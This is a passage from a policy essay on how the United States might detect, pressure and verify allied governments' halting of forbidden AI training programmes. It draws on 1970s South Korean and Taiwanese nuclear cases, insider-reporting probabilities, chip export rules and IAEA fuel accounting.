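Some laboratories have promised to host outside evaluators. In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to accepting embedded evaluators, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had pledged to match this. Later that month six American companies signed a White House accord that includes outside auditors, though NDTV Profit reports that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. All these promises come from American companies, so they would put evaluators in American laboratories rather than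 allied ones. They might still help, because Washington could more easily ask Mistral or a Korean laboratory to accept evaluators if OpenAI already had them.

Evaluators would lose their access if they doubled as spies. In 1999 the American press reported that the United States had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications, which seemed to confirm Iraq's accusations against the inspectors. A laboratory would probably let an evaluator report agreed findings to the laboratory's own government, and perhaps to Washington, but only if it knew in advance what the evaluator could report.

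**AI safety institutes**, the government bodies that test models, are the nearest equivalent to the French and West German diplomats who told Washington about reprocessing deals. South Korea set one up in November 2024, and France did the same in early 2025. Both countries belong to an international network of such institutes, whose founding members did not include Taiwan or the UAE. The British and American institutes have jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Staff who work together will sometimes mention things that worry them, which is legal. However, the institutes mostly see models that companies submit voluntarily, which would not include a secret project.

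**Suppliers' engineers** help customers install and tune large clusters, so they may notice a run much bigger than the customer has announced. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities, with a court order or similar legal demand, obtain data that American providers hold abroad. But a provider may know little about what its customers are doing. In August 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft needed this reporting to know where to look. It investigated and the next month cut off some of the unit's services, saying that it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content. The Guardian also reported that Microsoft executives worried that some employees in Israel had concealed what they knew, because they might have felt more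 loyal to their country than to the company.

**Investors** see a company's large purchases in its budgets. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42 in 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The deal included assurances to the US and UAE governments. ASML has a seat on Mistral's strategic committee. A director would learn about a plan to buy 20,000 chips, but probably not the result of a dangerous-capability test. If directors secretly passed such plans to Washington, founders would stop giving seats to American investors.

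### How likely is a tip?

Suppose that each person who knows about a forbidden project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. Nobody has measured this, so the figure is only an illustration. If the $n$ insiders decide independently, the chance that at least one reports is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{n}.$$

If each insider independently has a 1% chance of exposing a project each year, a project with 100 insiders has a 63% chance of being exposed in a given year. The chance is about 40% with 50 insiders, the size of Project 890's warhead team, and 18% with 20. These odds seem encouraging for large projects, and a project with 20 insiders would still have roughly a 63% chance of exposure over five years.

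Insiders do not decide independently, though. They work for the same managers, face the same penalties, and often believe in the project for the same reasons. Suppose instead that in nine projects out of ten nobody would ever report, while in the tenth each insider has a 10% chance of doing so. The average chance per insider is still 1%, but a project with 100 insiders has only a 10% chance of exposure, and one with 20 insiders has about 9%. Exposure now depends far more on whether the project has dissenters, as Taiwan's did from the start, than on how many insiders it has. A patron should therefore worry most about a popular project, such as a military model that an ally's engineers think their country needs to survive.

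There may also be only a few people who know a run's real purpose. A laboratory can tell most of its staff that the purpose is ordinary, and it will need to tell fewer people the truth as AI systems do more of the engineering.

### How far to trust one

A report can also be wrong, through malice, rumour or misunderstanding. Suppose that a patron watches 200 institutions in allied countries, of which 1 in 20 is hiding forbidden work. Its sources raise an alarm about 70% of the guilty institutions and 10% of the innocent ones. The chance that an alarm is right is then

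$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.70}{0.05 \times 0.70 + 0.95 \times 0.10} = \frac{0.035}{0.130} \approx 27\%.$$

The patron correctly accuses 7 of the 10 guilty institutions and wrongly accuses 19 of the 190 innocent ones. Nearly three-quarters of its accusations are false, even though its sources are fairly good, because innocent institutions are so much more common. If the sources caught only 18% of the guilty institutions, the figure for 20 insiders in one year, about 9% of its accusations would be correct.

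If a second source with the same accuracy independently raises an alarm about the same institution, the chance that the institution is guilty rises to about 72%. This may be one reason the CIA kept asking Chang to confirm what it had heard elsewhere. But two people repeating the same rumour count as one source. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials relied heavily on an Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, for the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. He had invented the laboratories, and German intelligence, which was handling him, had not let the Americans question him properly.

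Silence is weak evidence too. In the example, 174 institutions raise no alarm and 3 of them are guilty, so the chance that any one of them is guilty falls from 5% to 1.7%. That is reassuring about each institution, but the patron has still missed 3 of the 10 guilty ones. State Department scientists made a similar point about Taiwan in 1973, when they wrote of the "difficulty of negative proofs".

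### Spying on friends

Allies object when they catch the patron spying. In October 2013 Der Spiegel used documents taken by the former contractor Edward Snowden to report that the National Security Agency had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone. Merkel complained to President Obama and said publicly that friends should not spy on each other. Obama promised not to monitor the leaders of close allies unless there was a compelling national security reason. That exception is broad, and a dangerous AI programme would presumably meet it.

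A closer parallel to Chang came the following year, when German police arrested an employee of the country's foreign intelligence service for selling documents to the CIA. The German government told the CIA's station chief to leave the country, which allies almost never do to each other. The employee went to prison, but the alliance survived and the two countries' services kept working together.

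South Korea reacted more mildly in April 2023, when American intelligence documents leaked online. One described South Korean security officials worrying that artillery shells they might sell to the United States would end up in Ukraine, and it appeared to rest on intercepted communications. The opposition was furious, but President Yoon Suk-yeol's office played the matter down and suggested much of the leaked material was false. Yoon needed the American security guarantee more than an apology, and he went ahead with a state visit to Washington later that month. The declaration he signed there gave Seoul a larger say in American nuclear planning and reaffirmed South Korea's commitment to the NPT.

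One reply is that allies expect to be spied on and do it themselves. Bernard Kouchner, a former French foreign minister, said in 2013 that France eavesdropped too and was jealous of the Americans' greater means. German intelligence was also found to have monitored allied governments. On this view, governments express anger mostly for their voters, and finding a dangerous programme matters far more to a patron than a week of bad press.

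This seems right about intercepted phone calls, but less so about agents in a company. Taiwan's officials and politicians still call Chang Hsien-yi a traitor. Chang Jung-feng, once on President Lee Teng-hui's national security team, told the Taipei Times (2017) that Chang Hsien-yi's defection had cost the country a deterrent. The United States takes the same view when an ally spies on it. While Chang Hsien-yi was reporting to the CIA, an American court sentenced Jonathan Pollard, a navy intelligence analyst, to life in prison for passing secrets to Israel.

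An ally that discovered secret sources in its AI programme would also suspect a commercial motive. In 1995 France publicly accused five Americans, most of them diplomats, of political and economic espionage and asked Washington to recall them. If French counter-intelligence found a CIA source inside Mistral today, Paris would have trouble believing that the Americans cared only about safety, because OpenAI and Google compete for Mistral's customers. It might move French laboratories off American clouds and refuse American evaluators, ending the lawful contacts from which Washington would normally learn most. A patron that has such contacts should therefore limit secret recruitment to military projects, where few lawful sources have access and the commercial suspicion is weaker.

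## Applying pressure to an ally

A patron that knows what an ally is doing still has to get it to stop. American officials spent much of 1975 arguing about how to do this with South Korea, and settled on a narrower threat than the outcome might suggest.

### The loan and the French plant

In early July 1975 Ingersoll sent Kissinger a plan to ask South Korea to give up the French reprocessing plant, and Kissinger turned it down. In August Habib, Lord and George Vest, the head of the State Department's political-military bureau, tried again. They guessed that he saw the plan as undue pressure on an ally that already doubted the United States, and argued that leaving the matter alone would damage the alliance more than raising it.

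South Korea stood to lose a $132 million loan that the Export-Import Bank had proposed for Kori-2, the country's second American reactor, along with the bank's support for another $117 million in credits. Thomas Rees, who chaired the responsible House subcommittee, had written to the bank in June that he wanted South Korea to promise not to acquire its own reprocessing plant. Without that promise, his members would probably oppose the financing. The loan was in danger whatever Kissinger did, so Richard Sneider, the American ambassador in Seoul, could present the threat as a forecast. His instructions were to say that Washington expected serious difficulties in Congress, and to stay vague about any other consequences.

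Sneider could also offer US support for South Korea's participation in a regional reprocessing plant, according to Lodal and Elliott's summary. Washington wanted the plant to be outside South Korea but told Sneider not to say so yet. Officials thought cancelling the French contract would cost Seoul a few million dollars at most, compared with credits many times larger, and that the chances of Seoul agreeing were reasonably good.

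South Korea refused, and refused again on 23 October. By then Habib and Lord, two officials in Washington, saw "an element of bluff" in Seoul's position and believed that it expected the Americans to back down and finance the reactors anyway. But they admitted that South Korea might have taken the American objections seriously and decided to go ahead regardless, because it could buy reactors elsewhere. French companies had recently discussed selling it two. A clearer threat would work if Seoul was bluffing, but if it was determined to go ahead, the threat might only push it towards France.

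In November Habib and Lord set out the choices for Kissinger.

| Course | What Washington would do | Main drawback officials saw |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the plant | Demand access to it, limits on stored plutonium and a right to buy the plutonium | The United States would be vouching for a programme it distrusted |
| Short delay | Ask Park to wait two or three years, hinting that it understood his interest in a later weapons option | It would seem to condone a bomb |
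| Longer delay | Ask Park to wait five years, with no such hint | Park would have less reason to agree |
| Cancellation | Threaten to withdraw the loan, and ask Canada to apply pressure too | Seoul might turn to France and other suppliers |
| Cancellation, with a request to France | Also ask Paris to consider ending the sale | It might fail and harm relations with Paris |

Sneider favoured the short delay. Habib and Lord wanted cancellation, with the five-year delay as a fallback that would let Park retreat without embarrassment. *Your Meetings with the French and Canadian Ambassadors on Korean Reprocessing* (Lord and Miller, 1975) records Kissinger's decision to take the tougher line. Sneider would see the prime minister first, and Park only if that failed, so that Park could change course without having personally refused. The State Department's political-military bureau had objected that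 Washington had already avoided confronting Park directly twice, and that he would take a third indirect approach as a sign that it did not care enough. When Habib visited Seoul in December, he met Park but raised the plant afterwards with Park's secretary general, according to *US Department of State Cable, ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975).

Under this plan Washington would withdraw the loan request, forbid the reprocessing of American fuel, and warn that government cooperation on nuclear energy would suffer and that the plant affected the relationship as a whole. It would not break existing fuel contracts, stop private nuclear trade or threaten the alliance. But Hayes and Moon write in *Park Chung Hee, the US-ROK Strategic Relationship, and the Bomb* that the United States did threaten to rupture the alliance, especially after 1975. The two accounts can both be right, because the threats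 grew. In May 1976 the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, told his South Korean counterpart that Washington would review all its relations with Seoul if it insisted on nuclear weapons. Seoul's first large concession, dropping the French plant that January, came before this heaviest threat.

Canada and France strengthened the smaller threat. Canada insisted on a right of consent before anyone reprocessed fuel from the reactors it was selling to South Korea, and it could delay the sale because it was not yet final. France said the reprocessing contract was of little commercial interest and that it would not object to cancellation if the French company recovered its costs. It also agreed not to hurry. South Korea could still have bought reactors from France, but it had lost the supplier's support for the reprocessing plant.

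### What Seoul got for giving way

South Korea kept its reactors. Kori-2 began operating in 1983, as did the Canadian one. Nobody ever built the regional reprocessing plant.

Choi (2014), in *The first nuclear crisis in the Korean Peninsula, 1975–76*, argues that South Korea's leaders chose to use their young nuclear programme as a bargaining tool with Washington. Volpe (2024), in *Playing With Proliferation*, thinks this failed because South Korea could not yet produce any bomb material, and the Americans could cut off the import it needed. Other allies gained more. In the 1960s West Germany's nuclear industry helped it win a permanent seat on NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, where members discuss how they might use nuclear weapons. Japan joined the NPT only after Washington had promised stronger protection and the return of Okinawa. Volpe concludes that an ally bargains best when it is close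 enough to a bomb to worry its patron but can still stop easily.

The reassurance that Hayes and Moon consider so important did not last long. In 1977 President Carter announced that he would withdraw American ground troops from South Korea, and he did not suspend the plan until 1979. Park had given up the plant and then faced losing the troops anyway, which helps explain the burst of nuclear talk in Seoul in 1977, though he did not restart a full weapons programme.

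### Three protests in Taipei

Washington put more pressure on Taiwan, and had to do it repeatedly. In August 1976 American newspapers reported that Taiwan was secretly reprocessing fuel. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Briefing on Taiwanese Reprocessing* (1976) records officials telling members of Congress that the evidence did not show this. But the State Department thought it had conclusive evidence that INER was secretly trying to acquire reprocessing technology, and in September Unger demanded that no reprocessing take place in Taiwan.

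The cables Burr published show that the State Department told Unger not to express satisfaction with any assurance he received, so that the question would stay open. This was sensible, because within months Washington heard that INER was in touch with a Dutch company about reprocessing. Kissinger ordered another protest in his last weeks in office.

The Carter administration went much further in March 1977. It wanted Taiwan to suspend its research reactor, send its plutonium to the United States, and place all its present and future nuclear facilities under the two countries' nuclear agreement. By May, Unger could report that Taiwan was making an honest if reluctant effort to comply. It had closed the laboratory and ended its reprocessing contract. Most of INER's staff believed the cover story that the reactor was shut for routine maintenance. Burr points out that an authoritarian government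 could give way without worrying about public opinion, and the secrecy also helped.

By the time of the 1978 protest, a new American law allowed the president to stop nuclear exports to a country that broke its agreements. Chiang told Unger that the United States should take his word. Unger had never seen him so annoyed, but within a week Chiang gave his most categorical promise so far.

After Washington recognised Beijing in 1979, Taiwan seemed to have gained little from complying. It had given way three times and still lost its defence treaty, for reasons unrelated to INER. At a defence symposium in Taipei, a senior official argued for nuclear weapons, saying that "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer". Others at the meeting opposed him, and the American visit that May went smoothly. When Washington closed the programme in 1988, it made Chiang's successor, Lee Teng-hui, sign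 another renunciation.

### What research finds about such threats

Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that reassurance is only part of the explanation for nuclear restraint. Much of the earlier research held that a country under American protection does not need its own bomb. Gerzhoy argues that an ally in danger can never be sure its patron will stay, so it will be tempted to get nuclear weapons even while it is protected. The patron therefore has to threaten to leave unless the ally gives up the weapons, and promise to stay if it does. Gerzhoy expects this to work when the ally depends heavily on the patron's military help.

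Gerzhoy's main evidence is a detailed history of West Germany between 1954 and 1969. Miller (2016), reviewing the article in *Article Review 50*, cites Gerzhoy's count that 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Reassurance alone clearly did not satisfy them. Miller finds the West German case convincing but asks what exactly a patron has to promise. Hundreds of thousands of American troops seem not to have been enough, because Bonn began to show interest in nuclear weapons again after President Johnson dropped a plan for a shared NATO nuclear force. Miller also asks why allies start such programmes at all if they can foresee the patron's threat. One possibility is that Washington had no reputation for punishing them until the 1970s.

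That reputation is central to Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). He compared countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, collected the cases in which the United States imposed sanctions over nuclear weapons, and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail. He finds that since the late 1970s, when Congress made such sanctions credible, they have discouraged countries that depend on the United States from starting programmes but have failed to stop those already under way. The failures are visible because only isolated governments, with little to lose, still go ahead. Miller's dissertation, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, argues that threats can also stop a running programme if the country is dependent and had underestimated the chance of punishment, and Taiwan is one of his examples.

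The statistics are hard to interpret because the countries most dependent on the United States are often the ones it protects, and they may hold back because they feel safe. In a roundtable on Miller's later book, published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a network of historians and political scientists, one reviewer complained that he neglects the Soviet Union, which worked with the United States against the spread of nuclear weapons. Two others thought he pays too little attention to the supplier countries, which agreed in the mid-1970s to restrict what they sold. An AI patron today has no second superpower helping it in this way, and Chinese companies give away strong models.

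If Miller is right, pressure works best before a programme starts, and most allied AI programmes have already started. But his exception for governments that did not expect to be punished may still apply. Washington has never punished an ally over a training run, so allies probably think punishment is unlikely, and a first serious threat might surprise them as it surprised Taiwan.

### When an ally gives way

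A simple inequality helps to put these findings together. Let $V$ be what the programme is worth to the ally and $L$ its loss if the patron carries out the threat. The ally thinks there is a chance $p$ that the patron will do so if the work continues, and a chance $q$ that it will suffer the same loss even if it stops. The patron offers a reward worth $R$ for stopping. Continuing is worth $V - pL$ and stopping is worth $R - qL$, so the ally stops if

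$$R + (p - q)L > V.$$

Suppose $L$ is 100, $V$ is 40 and there is no reward. If $p$ is 0.6 and $q$ is 0.1, the left side is 50 and the ally stops. If $q$ rises to 0.3, the left side falls to 30 and the ally continues, although the threat is as large and as believable as before. A reward of 15 would make it stop again.

Each condition for a successful threat matches part of the inequality. The ally has to believe the threat ($p$) and the loss has to be large ($L$), which is why the French reactor offers worried Habib and Lord. Stopping the programme also has to bring relief, or $q$ rises towards $p$. Volpe quotes the bargaining theorist Thomas Schelling on the need for punishment to be "stopped or reversed when the enemy complies". CNAS (2019) argues that Washington has weakened its own sanctions by continuing to punish adversaries, such as Iran and Libya, after they limited their nuclear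 programmes. The Taiwanese official, speaking for an ally, made the same complaint in 1979.

The patron also has to be able to limit the threat to one country. If carrying it out would hurt other allies or the patron's own companies, the ally will doubt that the patron would do it, and $p$ falls. Washington could easily limit its threat to South Korea because the threat was over a loan for one reactor. This is harder with AI, as the American measures of 2026 show.

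### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June 2026 the US government issued a directive barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models made by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The episode shows how cutting off access works in practice, but not whether it would make an ally give up a programme, because the government was not trying to stop one.

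This lever acts faster than any other over an allied AI programme, apart from closing a cloud account. In 1975 Washington needed months to agree on what to say about a loan for a reactor that would not run for years, whereas here customers lost a working service almost at once.

It was also badly aimed. AI companies generally know their customers by account and payment details, which do not show citizenship, so Anthropic presumably could not separate foreigners from Americans in the time it had. Everyone lost the models, including Americans and customers in every allied country. A ban on one country would be easier to carry out, since AI companies already refuse service by location, as OpenAI did to developers in China in 2024. Individuals could get around such a ban with a foreign connection, but a government ministry or a large company would probably not try.

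The directive put no pressure on allies to change anything, because they lost access whatever they did. In the inequality, $p$ equalled $q$, so the term $(p - q)L$ was zero. The directive could only make them reconsider depending on American models.

It is hard to say how much the June interruption changed allied policy. Von der Leyen's complaint in December about restricted access to technology followed a year of American and Chinese measures, and she did not single this one out. Eighteen days is too short for anyone to build a replacement, but long enough for a bank or hospital to decide that it needs a second supplier. If a patron later threatened to cut off an ally's access, the threat would be more believable because of the interruption, but more allies would have a spare model ready, so $p$ would have gone up and $L$ down.

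### The chip rule of November

The second measure was a rule on advanced chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export licensing, released Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists two main parts. One requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The other applies worldwide to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other restricted countries.

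Singapore had signed the San Francisco Declaration the day before. Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Israel were three of its ten signatories, and all three faced new restrictions within days of signing. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's summary, chips for the United Arab Emirates need a licence unless only preapproved companies are involved. Israeli chip designers cannot get the rule's "authorized" status, so they face immediate disruption unless Washington has already approved them.

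The rule does not accuse Singapore's government of anything. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the text describes the five countries as presenting "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Megaspeed affair was an obvious reason to think so of Singapore. The text also says that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or trade blacklisting, which is quite an explicit threat to governments.

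Singapore answered politely. The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls* quotes a joint statement in which two ministries said they did not condone companies using Singapore to break other countries' laws, including export controls, and were talking to the Americans about "trusted access" for Singaporean companies. Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*, reports the same request from the digital minister, Josephine Teo. In Malaysia, the trade minister had said the week before that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. If Malaysia follows through, American pressure will have produced the kind of information that a patron cannot get from satellites.

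This looks like successful pressure, but Singapore had little reason to resist. Washington was asking it to stop chips leaking to China, and that trade is worth much less to Singapore than its reputation as a place to do business. A government defending its own national laboratory would have a much larger $V$.

Allies will also have noticed that companies with American headquarters do not need a licence for chips they send to the five countries, so long as they report what they do. A Singaporean cloud company now needs a licence that its American competitor in Singapore does not. Even if the rule's only purpose is security, allies may suspect a commercial motive, as they might with a spy in one of their laboratories. A government that has just signed an American security declaration may also wonder what it gained by signing. If loyal allies face the same controls as careless ones, $q$ is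 high again.

### New chips and chips already installed

The rule's worldwide part is the more interesting one for monitoring, because it reaches chips that have already left the United States. It applies when a data centre gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that American export rules use for chips. An H100 is rated at 16,000, so the limit is

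$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{16{,}000} = 750 \text{ chips}.$$

Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting work between sites. If a data centre that already has American chips later rents out more than the limit, its owner needs new authorisation. Before a sale, the exporter must get records of how the data centre checks its customers, and National Law Review explains that a refusal to provide them counts as a warning sign.

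A patron could adapt this to allied AI programmes by replacing "customers based in China" with "training runs above a certain size". A limit of 750 H100s would be low enough at first, since the forbidden run in the earlier example needed about 18,400 for 90 days. But if training methods become three times as efficient each year, a model of the same ability would need only about 680 after three years, which is under the limit.

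Enforcement is difficult because an embargo does not stop installed chips from working, and Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch. Under the rule, according to The Vanguard USA, operators that already serve restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence. Those that do not get one may face restrictions on future exports, which would not disable the chips they already have.

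This creates a timing problem that the nuclear cases did not have. In 1975 the reactor that South Korea wanted and the plant that Washington feared were both years away, so the threatened loss would have come about as soon as the forbidden gain. An ally with 50,000 chips in place could finish the forbidden run in three months, well before it missed the next delivery. If it had planned to double its chips every year, an embargo would leave it with half of what it wanted after one year and a quarter after two. That is a heavy loss, but most of it would come long after the run was finished.

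Companies such as Mistral train one model after another, and none of them would give up all its future hardware for a single training run. The threat of losing that hardware is therefore strong against an ordinary developer that wants to stay in business, but weak against a government that badly wants one military model and thinks it needs it soon.

### Dutch and German resistance

In the third case, Washington wants allies to help it restrict a rival. France and Canada were in the same position over Korean reprocessing, but the allies are less willing this time. The Dutch and German governments are resisting the MATCH Act, the bill on ASML's sales and servicing in China. Germany has a stake because Zeiss and Trumpf, both German, make the optics and lasers for ASML's most advanced machines.

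France could be flexible about its reprocessing contract with South Korea in 1975 because the contract was worth little to it. The Netherlands has more to lose, since China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. The Dutch government has given up smaller parts of this business after American pressure. It never let ASML ship its EUV machines to China, and in 2023 it began to require licences for some of the older models. American officials mostly applied that pressure in private, so the Dutch could present both decisions as their own policy. A law passed in Washington would prevent that, and it would be harder for an elected government to accept than a quiet request was for Park or Chiang.

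Congress helped in 1975, when Rees's letter made the threat to the loan believable and let Sneider blame somebody else. But Congress was then deciding whether to spend American money. The MATCH Act would regulate a Dutch company's dealings with a Chinese customer because the company's machines use American parts and technology. The Dutch can therefore object to the claim of authority as well as to the cost.

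The bill also shows how a patron can disable some equipment after delivery, since ending ASML's maintenance would gradually stop machines already in China. The same method could work against chip factories in an allied country. It would do much less against a data centre, where local staff can replace a failed chip with a spare.

### Allies build substitutes, slowly

Every threat gives allies a reason to depend less on the country that made it. In 1975 Habib and Lord warned that refusing credits would push South Korea towards other suppliers. They also noted that strict American rules were part of the reason American companies had lost the Brazilian reactor market, and that some people thought the policy was destroying the leverage it relied on. A patron that uses a threat today therefore reduces $L$ in the inequality for its next threat.

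The usual answer is that substitutes take years, and South Korea's experience with reactors supports it. The country bought two from France that started up in the late 1980s, and gradually learned to build its own. In 2009, more than thirty years after the dispute over the French plant, it won a contract to build four in the UAE. Even then it was not fully independent, because Westinghouse claimed that the South Korean design used its technology, and the two sides settled only in January 2025. Chips may be similar. China has spent enormous sums on replacing Nvidia's chips since Washington began to restrict Chinese purchases in 2022, but the size of the grey market suggests that Chinese companies still want Nvidia's.

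A dispute over a training run would last months, so no ally could build a chip industry in time to escape the pressure. The argument is even stronger for chipmaking machines. It fails for AI models, because an ally that loses access to an American model can download a Chinese one the same week.

Allies can also stockpile chips, which is quicker than building substitutes. Chinese companies did this with American chips before several rounds of controls. A government that expects trouble with Washington could openly and legally order two years' supply, and an embargo would then take two years to hurt. Such an order might be the first visible sign that an ally was preparing to ignore a limit, but it might equally come from a government that had watched the events of 2026 and wanted to be safe.

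## Confirming that the work has stopped

When an ally agrees to stop, its patron still has to find out whether it has. The ally also has an interest in its patron knowing, because a patron that cannot tell will probably keep its threats in place, and the ally will have gained little by conceding. American officials spent more than ten years trying to confirm that Taiwan's work had stopped.

### Counting fuel rods at INER

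The American experts who visited INER in January 1977 worried most about its work on heavy water and about its "hot laboratory", the shielded rooms for plutonium work. They concluded that much of what INER did was more relevant to nuclear explosives than to power stations. An IAEA inspector also found that the reactor's used fuel pool, where water cools the rods and absorbs their radiation, had an exit port that safeguards did not cover. Inspectors need to know every way out of such a pool, and Taiwanese officials, according to Burr, had apparently tried to conceal this one.

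Rods could have been removed unseen through the port, but the inspector had found no sign that anyone had done so. The Diplomat later wrote that inspectors had detected attempts to use the fuel outside the reactor, which goes further than the cables Burr describes. The IAEA's inspectors blamed Taiwan's poor cooperation rather than their own methods. That view was convenient for them, since a large part of an inspector's job is finding what a country does not volunteer.

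Taiwan closed the laboratory and suspended the reactor that spring. The State Department cable with the December terms for restarting the reactor also sets out how to account for its fuel. IAEA inspectors would measure the rods in the pool, watch Taiwanese staff move them to dry storage, and seal each storage place. The pool could hold no more than about 50 rods, a quarter of the reactor's core. At the reactor's later rate of 180 used rods a year, the pool would have reached that limit in a little over three months, so inspectors would have had to come at least that often. American officials would also keep unlimited access to all of Taiwan's nuclear facilities.

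The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (1997) adds that the IAEA installed more cameras at the reactor and that the United States demanded the return of some separated plutonium it had supplied for experiments. The United States also worked with INER's scientists on permitted projects, which let it keep track of what they were doing.

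Washington learned a good deal from these checks about the sites it already knew. Even there, converting facilities to other work took longer than stopping the old work. In September 1978 the State Department complained that INER had still not converted its laboratory for making plutonium metal to other uses, 15 months after the conversion should have begun.

Removing the used fuel took longer still. The State Department's *Chronology of TRR Conversion/Spent Fuel Return Program* starts in 1977, when both sides agreed to study shipping the fuel away and converting the reactor (the TRR, or Taiwan Research Reactor) to a safer type. INER's experts were still disparaging the American conversion plan in October 1980, and Taiwan did not agree to a work plan in writing until June 1982. In a State Department memorandum, *Taiwan Research Reactor TRR Spent Fuel*, Negroponte (1986) reported that the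 reactor had run "unabated" in the meantime and that about 2,000 rods were in storage. He put the cost of removing them at around $100 million, and the two sides had not settled who would pay most of it.

Two thousand rods are about eleven years of discharges. American analysts had estimated in 1972 that the reactor could make enough plutonium for two weapons a year, so the store may have held enough for about twenty, or fewer if the reactor ran below that rate. Even if inspectors could account for every rod, Taiwan needed only a separation plant to extract the plutonium, and in the 1980s it began to build one. Washington had a right of access to all of Taiwan's nuclear facilities throughout, but as far as the public record shows, it learned of the new plant mainly from Chang Hsien-yi.

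After Chang Hsien-yi left in January 1988, American specialists dismantled the plant and oversaw the removal of the reactor's heavy water and fuel, according to Cheung. Without heavy water, the reactor could not restart on its usual fuel. Other checks followed. The National Archives list includes State Department papers on visits that October to the military's Chungshan institute.

The fuel went by sea to Virginia and then by truck to the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina. The Department of Energy's *Environmental assessment on shipment of Taiwanese research reactor spent nuclear fuel* covered a first group of 474 rods. *Shipment of Taiwanese research reactor spent nuclear fuel (Phase 2)* proposed moving about 1,100 more, and the department's *The risks of the Taiwan research reactor spent fuel project* dealt with up to 118, including fragments of damaged fuel in cans. The total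 is about 1,700, fewer than the 2,000 in Negroponte's memorandum. These figures are plans and round numbers, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that any fuel went missing. Someone with the reactor's records could check each rod.

### South Korea after the suspension

In South Korea, Washington seems to have relied less on visits and more on its sources. In a June 1978 study, the CIA traced the staff of Project 890 to their new jobs. It described the later work of the missile engineers and warhead designers in some detail, and reported that the chemical-warhead team had moved to "non-offensive" research on chemical agents. The agency also knew about the missile test range at Anhung, which Hayes and Moon say had the cover name of a weather observatory. A new institute had taken over South Korea's reprocessing research and had orders from 1977 to test used fuel rods without reprocessing them.

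The study found no attempt to acquire an enrichment capability, but it noted that South Korea had bought laser systems that "suggest the beginning of a limited laser isotope separation (LIS) program". Seoul had shown no interest in the enrichment methods that a nuclear power industry would normally use, which made a weapons purpose more likely. Three months later, Washington told Taiwan to give up laser enrichment research altogether. Hayes and Moon mention no similar demand of South Korea, which continued its laser research.

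American companies may have helped South Korea's missile work. In August 1979 Congressman Anthony Beilenson wrote to Secretary Vance that South Korea had obtained engineering drawings, instructions and some assembly equipment for the Atlas Centaur rocket from firms around Los Angeles. That rocket had a range of about 8,000 kilometres, while Project 890's engineers had been designing a missile to reach 350 kilometres. Hayes and Moon could not establish what Vance did about the letter.

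When Chun Doo-hwan scrapped the remaining work in 1981, he also shrank the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), the country's main nuclear laboratory, and replaced "Atomic" in its name with "Advanced".

### The experiments South Korea declared in 2004

In the spring of 1982, within about a year of that reorganisation, chemists at the institute's site in Seoul separated plutonium. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), they put 2.5 kilograms of depleted uranium, the material left over from enrichment, into a research reactor for 82 days, which turned some of it into plutonium. They then dissolved the fuel and tried to recover the plutonium from the solution. South Korea said that the fuel had contained 0.7 grams of plutonium, about a ten-thousandth of what a Nagasaki-type bomb needs, and that less than 40 milligrams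 had ended up in the final solution.

The reactor was under safeguards, and South Korea had told the IAEA about the fuel. But South Korea's inventory of 31 May 1982 listed the fuel as still in the reactor, although the chemists had already dissolved it. The next year the country reported the same fuel as discarded and never irradiated.

Later, between 1993 and 2000, KAERI's scientists carried out at least ten uranium experiments related to laser enrichment. In early 2000 they produced 200 milligrams of enriched uranium. Its average enrichment was 10.2%, but some of it reached 77%, which is high enough for use in a weapon.

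| Work | When | Amount, as South Korea declared it | How the IAEA learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment | 1979 to 1981 | 700 grams of uranium oxide, barely enriched | It asked about published information; South Korea answered in October 2004 |
| Plutonium separation | 1982 | 0.7 grams in the fuel, under 40 milligrams in solution | It found particles in Seoul in 1997; South Korea admitted the experiment in March 2004 |
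| Making uranium metal | 1980s | About 154 kilograms of natural uranium | Inspectors uncovered part of it in 2004 |
| Laser enrichment | 2000 | 200 milligrams | South Korea declared it in August 2004 |

These activities stayed hidden from the IAEA for between four and more than twenty years. Inspectors found the plutonium because they had begun to wipe surfaces inside nuclear sites and analyse the dust. In November 1997 samples from the shielded cells beside the Seoul reactor contained two particles of slightly irradiated uranium with plutonium in it. The technique was new, so the agency treated the result cautiously. It raised the matter with South Korea in December 1999 but got no admission. Further samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and South Korea acknowledged the experiment the following March, more than six years after the first samples.

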